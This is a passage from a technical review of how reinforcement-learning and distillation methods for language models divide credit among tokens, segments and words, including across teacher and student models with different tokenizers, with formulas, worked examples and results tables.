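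Human raters preferred the summaries from macro-action training in 74% of comparisons for the smaller model and 69% for the larger one. For dialogue the figures were 52% and 56%, which are not clearly different from chance with 50 prompts per test. The share of programming problems solved at the first attempt rose from 4.9% to 5.5% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 7.0% to 9.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

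### Segments that begin where the model is unsure

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward itself, which macro-actions leave unchanged. It argues that tokens such as "Brit" and "cod", both in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, have no clear meaning until later tokens complete them, and that a reward model that reads from left to right cannot use those later tokens when it scores the earlier ones. Process reward models avoid this by scoring whole steps, but ordinary conversation has no obvious steps.

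Yin and colleagues find boundaries with entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain. A token starts a new segment if the entropy of the starting model's prediction at that point exceeds a cutoff:

$$-\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s_t) \log \pi(v \mid s_t) > 1.75,$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. A segment is therefore an open choice followed by tokens that largely follow from it. With the cutoffs that worked best, segments averaged about three to seven words.

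These boundaries also depend on the tokenizer. Suppose the choice of the next word has an entropy of 2.0, which is above the cutoff. If each candidate word is a single token, the word starts a new segment. If each candidate is two tokens, the entropy might divide into 1.2 for the first token and an average of 0.8 for the second. Neither exceeds the cutoff, so the word no longer starts a new segment.

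The reward model scores each segment and learns from ordinary preference pairs, using the average segment score as the score of the response. Policy training divides each segment's reward evenly among its tokens and then uses standard PPO. Rewards arrive throughout the response, so a choice is closer to its reward than with a single score at the end. But PPO still computes value estimates, probability ratios and advantages for each token, so the number of decisions stays the same.

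To show what is wrong with token rewards, Yin and colleagues compare a token-level and a segment-level reward model on an answer about Buddhism. The token-level model gave high rewards to only some of the letters in "Truths", "meditation" and "compassion". This isn't necessarily a mistake, even if it looks arbitrary, because the token that determines the word should get most of the credit. Their other example, an answer about earthquakes that repeats the same sentence, is more convincing. The token-level model still gave high rewards inside the repetitions, while the segment-level model gave the repeated sentences low rewards. Both examples were selected, so they can't show how common either problem is.

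The researchers also trained policies with different units of reward. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval after correction for length.

| Unit of reward | Phi3-mini Instruct | Phi3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.89% | 14.93% | 16.31% |
| Whole response | 27.05% | 19.39% | 21.20% |
| Sentence | 25.56% | not tested | not tested |
| Token | 27.82% | 22.48% | 23.84% |
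| Segment | 31.05% | 26.19% | 25.11% |

Segment rewards scored highest with all three models, beating token rewards by 3.2, 3.7 and 1.3 points. With Phi3.1-mini and Llama-3-8B, token rewards still beat whole-response rewards, by about 3 points on AlpacaEval and by 3.7 and 7.3 points on Arena-Hard. With Phi3-mini, token rewards were slightly ahead of whole-response rewards on AlpacaEval but behind on Arena-Hard, at 27.2% against 31.3%.

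The result for sentences does not support the idea that meaningful units are always better. Yin and colleagues split text at commas and colons as well as periods, so many of their "sentences" are clauses. Clauses have a clearer meaning than single tokens, but the "sentences" still did worse than tokens after the correction for length.

Other design choices made a larger difference than the unit. Yin and colleagues normalize the rewards before PPO uses them, subtracting the typical reward for that position in a response and dividing by the typical spread. Without this normalization, the win rate for segments on Phi3-mini fell from 31.05% to 19.64%. Putting a segment's whole reward on its last token gave 25.98%, below the result for token rewards. However, it gave the best score on Arena-Hard. Repeating the full reward at every token, so that a segment's total grows with its token count as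 in P2T, gave 26.34%.

Scoring segments also requires a reward model trained for that task. When a reward model for whole responses scored the segments, the win rate fell to 14.39%, below its level before training. This fits Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models for whole responses make errors on incomplete ones.

### Less noise or better boundaries

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, give a formula that separates two ways in which the choice of unit affects credit. If a response has $K$ segments, the total error is

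$$\sum_t (r_t - \bar r_t)^2 + K c^2.$$

Here $r_t$ is the true reward of token $t$, $\bar r_t$ is the reward that every token in its segment receives, and $c^2$ is the noise in each segment's reward. The first part is the error from giving different tokens the same reward, and the second is noise that grows with the number of segments.

Suppose a response has six tokens with true rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and $c^2$ is 0.2. Each segment's reward is the average of its tokens' true rewards.

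| Division | Misfit | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six single tokens | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Three groups of two | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Two groups of three | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One group of six | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.16 |

The groups of two have a smaller error than single tokens only because there are fewer rewards to estimate. The middle group still joins a bad token to a good one. The two groups of three reduce the error much further because the boundary between them falls where the reward changes. An experiment that compares only single tokens with well-chosen segments can't show how much of the improvement comes from having fewer rewards to estimate and how much comes from where the boundaries fall.

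The formula assumes that every segment has the same amount of noise, whatever its length, and it does not take meaning into account. Li and colleagues describe their segments as semantic, but they place the boundaries where a reward model's token scores jump.

### Groups that ignore meaning

Chai and colleagues used the smaller models to compare their rules for ending macro-actions. Fixed groups had five tokens for summaries and dialogue, and ten for code. The first two rows show reward scores, and the last shows the percentage of programming problems solved on the first attempt.

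| Task | Ordinary PPO | Fixed length | Parsed phrases | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.83 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| Dialogue | 1.31 | 1.55 | 1.64 | not reported |
| Code | 4.92% | 5.45% | 5.56% | 5.26% |

On summaries, fixed groups of tokens, which ignore grammar, did slightly better than parsed phrases. Parsed phrases did better on the other two tasks, but fixed groups still achieved 73% of the parsed phrases' improvement over PPO on dialogue and 83% on code. Most of the benefit therefore did not require meaningful boundaries.

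The remaining differences are small, and the comparison is flawed. It put parsed phrases at a disadvantage wherever the method fell back on ordinary PPO, and fixed groups at a disadvantage on dialogue, where groups of ten scored higher than the groups of five in the table.

For summaries, the highest reward score came from treating the whole response as one macro-action, with no internal boundaries. But GPT-4's ratings favored groups of five, so the higher reward may not have meant better summaries. A short horizon is also not enough by itself. RLOO, a relative of GRPO that treats the response as one action, scored only 0.81 on the same task, about the same as PPO. RLOO also compares each response with others to the same prompt instead of using a value network, so it differs from PPO in more than the size of the action.

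In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) explicitly allow segments that lack a complete meaning. Their method, SPO, estimates values by restarting the policy at segment boundaries, as VinePPO does between steps. The main reason to use larger segments is to save computation.

The version of SPO for short solutions places a boundary after every five tokens to which the policy gave a low probability. Tokens that the policy was nearly certain to choose hardly change the value, so they aren't counted. With nine restarts per boundary, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% on GSM8K, compared with 45.7% for GRPO.

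Guo and colleagues then varied the size of the segments. Boundaries after every two low-probability tokens worked slightly better than after every five, while boundaries after every hundred worked much worse. Since the finer division did not lose accuracy, small units do not seem harmful in themselves. They seem to cause trouble when the estimates are poor, as they often are with a value network, and much less when enough sampling makes the estimates reliable.

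Boundaries based on low-probability tokens gave higher accuracy than either line breaks, which usually mark the steps of a solution, or segments of a fixed number of tokens, even though they used the fewest restarts. Placement therefore matters, but the best places were where the next token was uncertain rather than where a step ended. Yin and colleagues' entropy rule works in a similar way. However, the perplexity rule in *MA-RLHF* also responds to surprising tokens, and it did worst of the three rules in the table.

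SPO also updates the policy only at the low-probability tokens within each segment, ignoring tokens that were almost certain. Without this restriction, its accuracy was 55.0%. Adding the same restriction to GRPO, which has no segments, raised accuracy from 45.7% to 53.6%. Restricting the updates and dividing the response into segments thus each produced most of the improvement alone, and the restriction helped nearly as much as the segments.

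For long solutions, SPO uses segments with a fixed number of tokens, regardless of meaning. These segments were enough for a large gain over GRPO when the model's context was short, but the gain almost disappeared when the context was longer. On 500 competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model limited to about 2,000 tokens of context scored 73.6% after SPO training and 62.0% after GRPO. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%.

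### The case for meaningful units

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, divide a response's score with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. The players are pieces of the response, which can be tokens, parsed phrases or sentences. For a set $S$ of pieces, $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for the response with all other pieces blanked out. If there are $N$ pieces, piece $i$ receives

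$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where the sum runs over all sets that do not contain $i$. This is the average change in score when piece $i$ joins the others, taken over every possible order of joining. The shares add up to the score of the whole response, and each piece's share goes to its last token.

Splitting a word into tokens can change its share of credit under the Shapley value, which is a reason to keep words whole. Suppose a review scores 1 if it contains both "deeply" and "moving", and 0 otherwise. With the two words as players, each gets 1/2. If the tokenizer splits "moving" into "mov" and "ing", there are three players, all necessary, and each gets 1/3, so "moving" gets 2/3 in total and "deeply" gets 1/3. Using whole words as players avoids this, as does grouping the pieces of each word. The Owen value, the approximation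 that Cao and colleagues use, works with such groups. If it keeps "mov" and "ing" together, "moving" gets 1/2 again.

Cao and colleagues use phrases mainly to reduce computation, though they also note that phrases are coherent units. An exact calculation needs the reward model's score for all $2^N$ subsets of the $N$ pieces, and even the approximation requires computation that grows with the square of $N$. In their comparison on summaries, phrases produced more reward per hour of computing than tokens did. They ran each version only once, and the result does not show that phrases would do better with unlimited computing.

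The same study does show that assigning credit well matters more than spreading it out. On summaries, the final score was 1.60 with the usual single reward, 1.68 with that reward divided evenly among all tokens, and 4.35 with Shapley shares. On a dialogue task, even division lowered the score from 6.93 to 6.17, while Shapley shares raised it to 7.31.

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue more directly for units based on meaning. People judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and these judgments apply to sentences. Preference data therefore contain little information about single tokens, and deriving precise token rewards from them mostly adds noise. The method first divides the reward among sentences by replacing each one with variants and measuring how the score changes. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

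The researchers compared the full method with each of its two stages alone. Dividing rewards only among sentences made early training steadier, and dividing them only among tokens was more likely to become unstable at high learning rates. This supports their argument about noise. But the token version finished with a higher reward than the sentence version, and the full method finished with the highest.

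Comparisons of the trained models' responses also do not show whether sentences or tokens are better. With a language model as judge, the full method beat the sentence version by 54.5% to 35.4% and the token version by 48.6% to 41.6%. With a separate reward model as judge, its margin was smaller against the sentence version (49.5% to 44.6%) than against the token version (52.2% to 43.5%). The results of Chen and colleagues favor combining the two levels rather than replacing tokens with sentences.

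### An experiment to separate the explanations

To test fairly whether meaningful boundaries matter, researchers could parse each response into phrases, then shuffle the phrase lengths within it. Phrases of 2, 4 and 3 tokens, for example, might become units of 4, 3 and 2. Only the boundaries would move, while the number and lengths of the units stayed the same, so both versions would have equally many credits to estimate and the same distance to the final reward. If the parsed phrases still trained better models over several runs, their meaningful boundaries would be the likely reason. If both versions did equally well, the benefit of grouping would have to come from something else.

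A third version, token-by-token PPO with a higher $\lambda$, would test whether making credit fade more slowly is enough. For groups averaging five tokens, a $\lambda$ of about 0.99 per token matches 0.95 per group. If this also removed the advantage of the shuffled units, the original problem would have been PPO's $\lambda$ setting rather than its use of tokens.

The comparisons so far also leave out the most obvious larger unit, the single word. A fourth version could join only the tokens that belong to the same word. English averages about 1.2 tokens per word, so this would shorten the horizon by less than a fifth. A large improvement from such a small change would be good evidence that splitting words harms credit assignment.

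## Supervision from a teacher or reward model with another tokenizer

Some training methods use a second model to score responses, and that model often has a different tokenizer. This causes difficulty when it scores single tokens, because one model's tokens may not exist in the other's vocabulary. A score for a finished response avoids the problem because the text is the same for both models.

### Mapping scores by character position

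Both sets of tokens cover the same characters, so a program can match them by character position. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* uses this to find the policy token at the end of each sentence. If each word has its own score, the trainer also needs a rule for words with several tokens.

*Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation* (2024) uses a large language model to rate the words of a generated search query for relevance, then copies each word's rating to all of its tokens. If "relevant" is rated 2, the tokens "re" and "levant" each get 2, and so do "relev" and "ant" under another tokenizer. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) also gives all tokens of a word the same reward, and describes the rewards as independent of tokenization differences.

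If each token in a word gets a reward of 2, the word's total reward is 4 when it is split into two tokens and 2 when it is a single token. This is harmless if the trainer multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own reward, because the token gradients add up to the whole word's gradient, weighted by 2 in both cases. But if the trainer adds up rewards over the rest of the response, as PPO usually does, words with more tokens count for more.

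*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewards each of the policy's tokens with the log-probability that a separate model, the verifier, gives to the same text. If the two models tokenize the text differently, the method splits each verifier token's log-probability among the policy tokens it overlaps, in proportion to the characters they share. Suppose the policy writes "unhappiness" as "un" and "happiness", while the verifier's tokens are "unhappi" and "ness", with log-probabilities of −2.8 and −0.3. The token "un" has two of the seven letters in "unhappi", so it gets two sevenths of −2.8, or −0.8. The token "happiness" gets the remaining −2.0 plus the −0.3 for "ness", or −2.3. The two rewards add up to −3.1, as do the verifier's two log-probabilities.

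Dividing by letters is only a convention, since most of the verifier's surprisal might have come from the first two letters. The total is also not preserved in the next step, where Gorbett and Shirazi standardize each token's reward against the rewards at the same position in other responses to the prompt. One extra split early in a response shifts all later tokens by one position and changes which tokens they are compared with.

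The method still improved all six small models tested, which won 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons with their starting versions. One of these models also won 55.8% when trained with a verifier that had random weights, compared with 59.2% or more with real verifiers. A random verifier gives nearly every token the same probability, so a policy token's reward depends mainly on how many verifier tokens it covers. Some of that small gain could therefore come from segmentation.

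### A teacher's score for every token

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own responses, using a usually stronger teacher model to score them. The student samples a response, the teacher computes a probability for each token in it, and the token's advantage is

$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the student that wrote the response. Training reinforces tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does. Every token gets its own signal, and the teacher needs only one pass through the response.

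The formula assumes that both models choose from the same tokens after the same text. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (Niu, Xiao et al., 2026) gives an example where this fails. Llama's tokenizer encodes "120" as one token, and Qwen's encodes it as three single-digit tokens. A Qwen teacher has no token "120", so the first term of the formula is undefined. Even if the teacher's vocabulary contains the student's token, that token may never have appeared at that point in a word in the teacher's training data. The probability the teacher assigns it would then reflect the odd segmentation more than the quality of the text.

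The usual approach is to decode the student's response to text and re-encode it with the teacher's tokenizer. The teacher then scores tokens from its own vocabulary, but their boundaries may differ from those of the student's tokens.

### One word with two sets of boundaries

Suppose the teacher's tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness", and the student wrote it as "unhapp" and "iness". An aligned chunk is the shortest stretch of text that begins and ends at a boundary in both segmentations. Here the two segmentations share no boundary inside the word, so the whole word is one aligned chunk.

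| Model | Log-probabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | "un" −1.2, "happi" −0.6, "ness" −0.2 | −2.0 |
| Student | "unhapp" −2.5, "iness" −0.5 | −3.0 |

The totals are comparable because both refer to the same word. The gap is +1.0, so the teacher gives this spelling-out of the word 2.7 times the probability that the student does. Training should make the word more likely, but the student's update needs a number for each of its two tokens, and the teacher's three log-probabilities do not determine them. All of these divisions add up to +1.0:

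| Rule | "unhapp" | "iness" |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the gap evenly | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Map the teacher's scores by character, then subtract the student's | +0.82 | +0.18 |
| Divide the gap in proportion to the student's log-probabilities | +0.83 | +0.17 |
| Divide the teacher's total evenly, then subtract the student's scores | +1.50 | −0.50 |

The last rule penalizes "iness", although the teacher prefers the word as a whole. Requiring the shares to add up to the gap is also a choice. A trainer that treated the word as a single macro-action would give both tokens the full +1.0.

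### Training only where boundaries match

He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleOPD*, avoid the question by using the teacher's score only where one student token and one teacher token cover exactly the same text:

1. A program moves through both token sequences from the beginning of the response.
2. If the next two tokens start at the same place and contain the same text, the student's token gets the teacher's log-probability.
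3. If they differ, the program advances through whichever sequence is behind until the two meet again.
4. Every unmatched student token gets the student's own log-probability as its target, so its advantage is zero.

Both tokens of "unhappiness" would therefore get no score. The student's single token "120" would get none either, although adding up the teacher's scores for the three digits would be a natural way to score it. He et al. exclude such cases too, arguing that there is no unique way to combine several teacher scores.

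The teacher was SU-01, a model trained to write mathematical proofs. On ProofBench, a set of proof problems scored by a judge model, two students with the teacher's tokenizer gained 12.3 and 22.7 points. Three students with other tokenizers gained 12.7, 15.6 and 22.8 points, so losing the unmatched tokens did no obvious harm.

Two more students, GLM-4.7-Flash and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, gained only about 9 points each, and Gemma's score on a second benchmark fell from 68.8 to 67.5. He and colleagues suggest that Gemma's very different tokenizer makes transfer harder. But they also trained both models with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, and on responses of at most 6,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the other students. One of those other students gained 17.1 points instead of 22.8 when its limit was cut to 6,000, so the tokenizer is only one possible cause.

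SU-01 writes very long solutions, so its scores on the tokens that end a response discouraged students from stopping, and responses grew until they hit the length limit. He et al. largely solved the problem by setting the advantage of those tokens to zero and adding the penalty for drift.

### Whether the unmatched tokens are worth adding

Training only on matching tokens seems wasteful if the two vocabularies have little in common. In *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it leaves out. They trained three students on mathematics and code, using the teacher's predictions only where tokens matched one-to-one. The table shows the share of the combined vocabulary that both models have, the share of tokens written by the student that matched, and average accuracy.

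| Teacher → student | Shared vocabulary | Matched tokens | Before training | Matched tokens only | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3.2-3B | 64.3% | 93.6% | 27.0% | 32.9% | 31.6% |
| Granite-4.1-8B → Phi-4-mini | 39.5% | 97.0% | 36.6% | 42.5% | 41.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B → Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 64.9% | 85.6% | 29.6% | 47.4% | 46.6% |

Vocabulary overlap poorly predicts how often tokens match. The pair with the least overlap had the most matches, because most of the entries that differ are rarely used. At the matched positions, both models also assigned about 99% or more of their probability to shared tokens.

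Hou and colleagues then supervised the remaining chunks too, by penalizing the squared difference between the two models' total log-probabilities for each chunk. They tried six penalty weights on each of the three model pairs. Accuracy fell in all 18 settings, by 0.27 to 1.20 percentage points.

The cosine similarity between the added loss's gradients and the main gradients was near zero for two pairs and initially negative for the third. The added gradients also grew relative to the main ones during training. Hou and colleagues suggest that this may explain the lower accuracy.

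The experiment tests only one way to supervise these chunks, the squared difference, which does not divide the gap among the student's tokens. For "unhappiness", its gradient reinforces "unhapp" and "iness" with a weight of 2.0 each, twice the full gap. Methods that divide the gap among the tokens would make much smaller updates and might not do the same damage.

Some kinds of text, such as numbers, also go unmatched more often than others. Qwen's tokenizer encodes each digit separately and Llama's groups digits in threes, so the first student in the table got no direct feedback on numbers with two or three digits. On longer numbers, it got direct feedback on at most the last digit. Its accuracy in mathematics still rose from 18.3% to 26.6%. Feedback on the surrounding text was evidently enough for a large improvement, though it might not be for tasks that depend on long calculations.

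### Dividing the gap within minimal chunks

Niu and colleagues do train on unmatched tokens. Their method works in three steps:

1. It takes the next token from each sequence and extends whichever piece of text is shorter, one token at a time, until the two are identical. This produces one aligned chunk, and the process repeats from there. Niu and colleagues prove that it finds every shared boundary, so no chunk could be smaller.
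2. It adds up each model's log-probabilities within the chunk. Call the totals $L_T$ for the teacher and $L_S$ for the student.
3. It divides the gap in proportion to the student's own log-probabilities:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\log p_i}{L_S}\,(L_T - L_S),$$

where $p_i$ is the student's probability for token $i$. When the chunk has one student token, this is simply the gap between the totals.

*CSD* (2026) finds the same kind of chunk from character positions. It then matches the two models' predictions for a set of possible texts and puts all remaining probability into one category.

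In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, the teacher encodes "120" as three single-digit tokens with log-probabilities of −1.81, −1.26 and −4.04, which total about −7.12. The student encodes it as one token with a log-probability of −9.21, so that token's advantage is +2.09. In the opposite case, the teacher encodes an ellipsis and a closing bracket as one token, while the student uses two. The log-probability gap of −1.33 is split into −0.63 for the ellipsis and −0.70 for the bracket.

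The formula gives all tokens in a chunk the same sign and, sensibly, gives zero to a token that had probability 1 under the student. But each token's share depends only on the student's probabilities. If the teacher gave a low probability only to the end of a word, most of the penalty could still fall on the beginning because the student had given the beginning a lower probability than the end.

Niu and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which raised the Llama model's average score on six benchmarks by 5.6 points, from 35.1% to 40.7%. A Qwen3 student with the same tokenizer as the teacher gained 5.5 points. They conclude that a tokenizer mismatch does not weaken distillation.

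The students' different starting scores make this comparison harder to interpret. The Qwen student started at 52.6%, so it had less room to improve. The Llama student started at 1.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would score about 25%. Many of its answers must have been in a form that the scoring program could not read, so some of its improvement on that test may come from better formatting.

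### Using the teacher's other predictions

A teacher produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities of tokens that aren't in the response can determine how to divide a chunk. In the "unhappiness" example, the teacher gives "un" a probability of 0.30. Suppose the next tokens that begin with "happ" have a total probability of 0.60. The teacher's probability for text that starts with "unhapp" is then at least 0.18, which can serve as a target for the student's first token.

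*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea by converting the teacher's whole prediction into the student's vocabulary. It assigns each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that the teacher token starts with. If "Br" is the longest matching student token for both "Bread" and "Break", the method adds the teacher's probabilities for those two tokens and uses the sum as the target for "Br". Any probability without a matching student token goes into a leftover category. For student tokens that cover several teacher tokens, the method multiplies probabilities as in the example above.

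This correction affects less than 1% of positions, but some of them are critical. The student in the experiments has a single token for the marker that closes its reasoning, while one teacher's tokenizer splits the marker into three. None of the teacher's tokens begins with the full marker, so without the correction the target for the student's marker token would be close to zero, and the student would learn never to finish reasoning.

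Whitespace caused a much larger failure. With one teacher, the share of programming problems the student solved fell from 49% to 9%. Wang and colleagues traced this to tokens containing only spaces or tabs, where the target reflected how the teacher's tokenizer divides indentation. For example, a tokenizer might encode eight spaces as a token of seven and attach the eighth to the next word. A student that learned to write the seven spaces but followed them with a word that had no leading space would produce broken code. Ignoring about 3.5% of the aligned positions in code prevented the drop.

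With these corrections, the method beat the strongest alternative by 3.7 to 6.6 points on average across six benchmarks, depending on the teacher. It closed between a third and 44% of the gap between student and teacher.

### Completing a token without prescribing the pieces

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Alignment*, object to one part of this conversion. After the student writes "Br", several tokens could complete the teacher's "Bread", such as "ead" or "eads". The conversion sets a separate target for each of them. Liu and colleagues argue that the teacher only determines what text should follow, and that dividing the probability among the student's tokens is an artifact of the student's vocabulary. Their method, event completion, works as follows:

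1. Before the student writes "Br", it converts the teacher's prediction into the student's vocabulary, as Wang and colleagues do.
2. It groups teacher tokens that begin with one another, such as "Bread" and "Breads", and adds up their probabilities. Call the total $M$.
3. After the student writes "Br", it finds the set $C$ of all student tokens that begin with the missing letters "ead".
4. It adds the loss

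$$-M \log \sum_{u \in C} p(u \mid s'),$$

where $s'$ is the student's state after "Br".

Suppose the teacher gives "Bread" and "Breads" a total probability of 0.6, and the student gives "ead" 0.3 and "eads" 0.1. The loss is $-0.6 \ln 0.4 = 0.55$. Swapping the student's two probabilities would not change it, because only their sum matters. This discards information, since the teacher may strongly prefer "Bread" to "Breads". The loss of information is small in practice, because tokens that run past the missing letters made up only 2.1% of the completion probability with one teacher and 0.6% with the other.

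Liu and colleagues tested the argument by comparing gradients with a reference, the gradient of an objective that sums over all the ways the student could write the teacher's text. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the reference, and a score of 0 means no better than making no update.

| Supervision after the first piece | Qwen3-32B as teacher | GLM-Z1-9B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.88 |
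| One chosen completion | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| All valid completions together | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Requiring one particular completion was worse than giving no supervision at that point. This is the most direct evidence that an arbitrary choice among a student's tokens can distort an update, but it covers only single updates, and the reference depends on the same assumption, that all ways of writing the text are equally good.

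The trained models also improved, especially at programming. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, a small student solved 31.0% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 15.4% using Wang and colleagues' method and 11.5% before training. With GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, it solved 28.3%, compared with 22.0% using Wang and colleagues' method. The completion loss may not account for the whole difference, because Liu and colleagues also keep only part of the earlier method's supervision and measure the mismatch between predictions differently.

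The completion loss applies only when the student's token is shorter than the teacher's. For example, it adds nothing for the teacher's "un" in "unhappiness", because the student's token, "unhapp", is longer.

### Moving credit toward uncertain tokens

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, argue that finding matching chunks and assigning credit within them are separate problems. Their method, also called CAST, handles the second problem with a rule based on the student's uncertainty and the teacher's consistency:

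1. It finds aligned chunks as Niu and colleagues do, and divides the teacher's total for each chunk evenly among the student's tokens.
2. It regroups the aligned tokens into blocks of six, ignoring the chunk boundaries.
3. It adds up the gaps between teacher and student within each block to get a total $A$.
4. It divides this total among the block's tokens:

$$\hat A_i = A\, \frac{u_i s_i}{\sum_j u_j s_j}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{\delta_i + \epsilon}.$$

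Here $u_i$ is the entropy of the student's prediction, which is high when the student is unsure. The quantity $\delta_i$ is the average jump between the teacher's score for token $i$ and the scores of its neighbors in the block, and $\epsilon$ is the average of these jumps, with a minimum of 0.1. A token therefore gets more credit if the student was unsure and the teacher's scores around it are steady. Tokens without a reliable match get no credit, but a penalty keeps the student close to its starting model on those tokens.

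In one block from a training run, three uncertain tokens received 46%, 29% and 26% of the credit, while the digits and operator in $2^6$ received almost none. Across that response, tokens that continue a word got about half the credit they would have received under an equal split. This fits the earlier argument that the later tokens of a word are often determined by the earlier ones and should receive little credit.

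The regrouping loses token-level detail. Only 19% of the student's tokens are in aligned chunks that contain several student tokens. Most of the others have their own teacher score, which CAST merges into a block total. Suppose three matched tokens have gaps of +2.0, −1.5 and +0.4, for a total of +0.9. If their weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, their credits are +0.09, +0.54 and +0.27. Training then reinforces the second token, although the teacher gave it a lower probability than the student did.

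A block boundary can also fall inside a chunk. Dividing the teacher's total for "unhappiness" evenly and subtracting the student's scores gives +1.5 for "unhapp" and −0.5 for "iness". If the two tokens are in different blocks, the first block's total rises by 1.5 and the second's falls by 0.5, although the whole word should receive +1.0.

### How CAST compares with other methods

Yang and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into two students, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Only 19.3% of the teacher's vocabulary has a match in Mistral-7B's, compared with 72.3% in Llama-3.1-8B's. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and code.

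| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 44.33% | 42.08% |
| Likelihood matching on whole chunks | 26.52% | 40.87% |
| Chunk alignment | 41.40% | 41.75% |
| Pairing tokens by smallest edit distance | 44.02% | 41.40% |
| Matching probabilities by rank, ignoring which token they belong to | 44.77% | 42.55% |
| CAST | 47.22% | 43.87% |

Three of the four alternatives left each student worse than before distillation. The drops were largest for Mistral, which shares the least vocabulary with the teacher. With chunk alignment, most of Mistral's drop came from code, where accuracy fell from 28.0% to 13.9%.

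The chunk alignment result conflicts with Niu and colleagues' experiments, in which their method raised Llama's average by 5.6 points with the same teacher. Yang and colleagues say their version divides each chunk's credit evenly, whereas Niu and colleagues divide it in proportion to the student's log-probabilities. The starting models and training prompts also differed. A method's success in one of these studies is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another setup.

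The gap of almost six points between CAST and chunk alignment also reflects differences other than credit assignment. CAST trained on two responses per prompt instead of one, which doubled the amount of generated text, and it used the drift penalty. With one response per prompt and no penalty, CAST still reached 46.00%.

### How far the uniform-credit control isolates placement

To test credit placement alone, Yang and colleagues trained a version that divides each block's total equally but keeps the two responses, the clipping, and the penalty. It scored 45.07% with Mistral, 2.15 points below CAST. Shuffling CAST's weights within each block gave 44.17%. Over three training runs each, CAST averaged 47.01% and equal division 44.81%, and the ranges did not overlap. Credit placement within a block therefore seems to matter.

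But the comparison does not show that CAST solves a problem caused by different tokenizers, because both versions pool credit over six tokens, most of which already had their own teacher score. To isolate the tokenizer problem, researchers could leave those tokens' gaps unchanged and apply CAST's weights only inside chunks with several student tokens. If most of the improvement disappeared, it would have come from moving credit between tokens that had no boundary problem.

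The size of the gain is also uncertain. Almost 90% of the 2.15 points comes from 75 problems across three years of the AIME competition. Yang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from each run by its score on the same six benchmarks, which they acknowledge can inflate the results. The three-run averages also exclude runs that collapsed. Out of six attempts, one collapsed with CAST, three with equal division and none with plain chunk alignment. Six attempts are too few to show that CAST is more stable than equal division.

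### The same gain with a shared tokenizer

Yang and colleagues also used CAST to distill Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B, which has the same tokenizer. Every token then has an exact teacher score, so there is no chunk to divide and no need to pool credit. CAST still pooled it, but in blocks that end at punctuation marks.

| Credit within a block | Different tokenizers (Mistral-7B) | Same tokenizer (Qwen3-1.7B) |
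|---|---|---|
| Equal | 45.07% | 46.42% |
| CAST's weights, shuffled | 44.17% | 45.48% |
| CAST's weights | 47.22% | 48.68% |

With the same tokenizer, CAST scored 2.26 points higher than equal division, close to its 2.15-point advantage with different tokenizers. It also scored 2.55 points higher than a standard distillation method that matches the teacher's prediction at every token. These results come from single runs. Blocks of six tokens gave a lower average of 47.12% in this setting.

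CAST's advantage did not shrink when the teacher and student split the text into the same tokens. Most of its benefit therefore more likely comes from concentrating credit on uncertain tokens within a phrase than from repairing the damage caused by mismatched boundaries.

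## Comparing rewards and probabilities across tokenizers

Benchmark accuracy does not depend on how a model splits its answers into tokens, so it is a fair way to compare distillation methods. Log-probabilities, implicit rewards and shares of tokens are harder to compare, because a difference between two models may come from the models themselves or from how their tokenizers split the text.

### Averages per token

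Suppose two models with different tokenizers each give a 60-character text a total log-probability of −30. If the first model splits the text into 10 tokens and the second into 15, their averages are −3.0 and −2.0 per token. The second model seems to predict the text better, although both predict it equally well.

The usual correction divides by the length of the text instead. Dividing by $\ln 2$ as well converts the result to bits, and both models then score the same:

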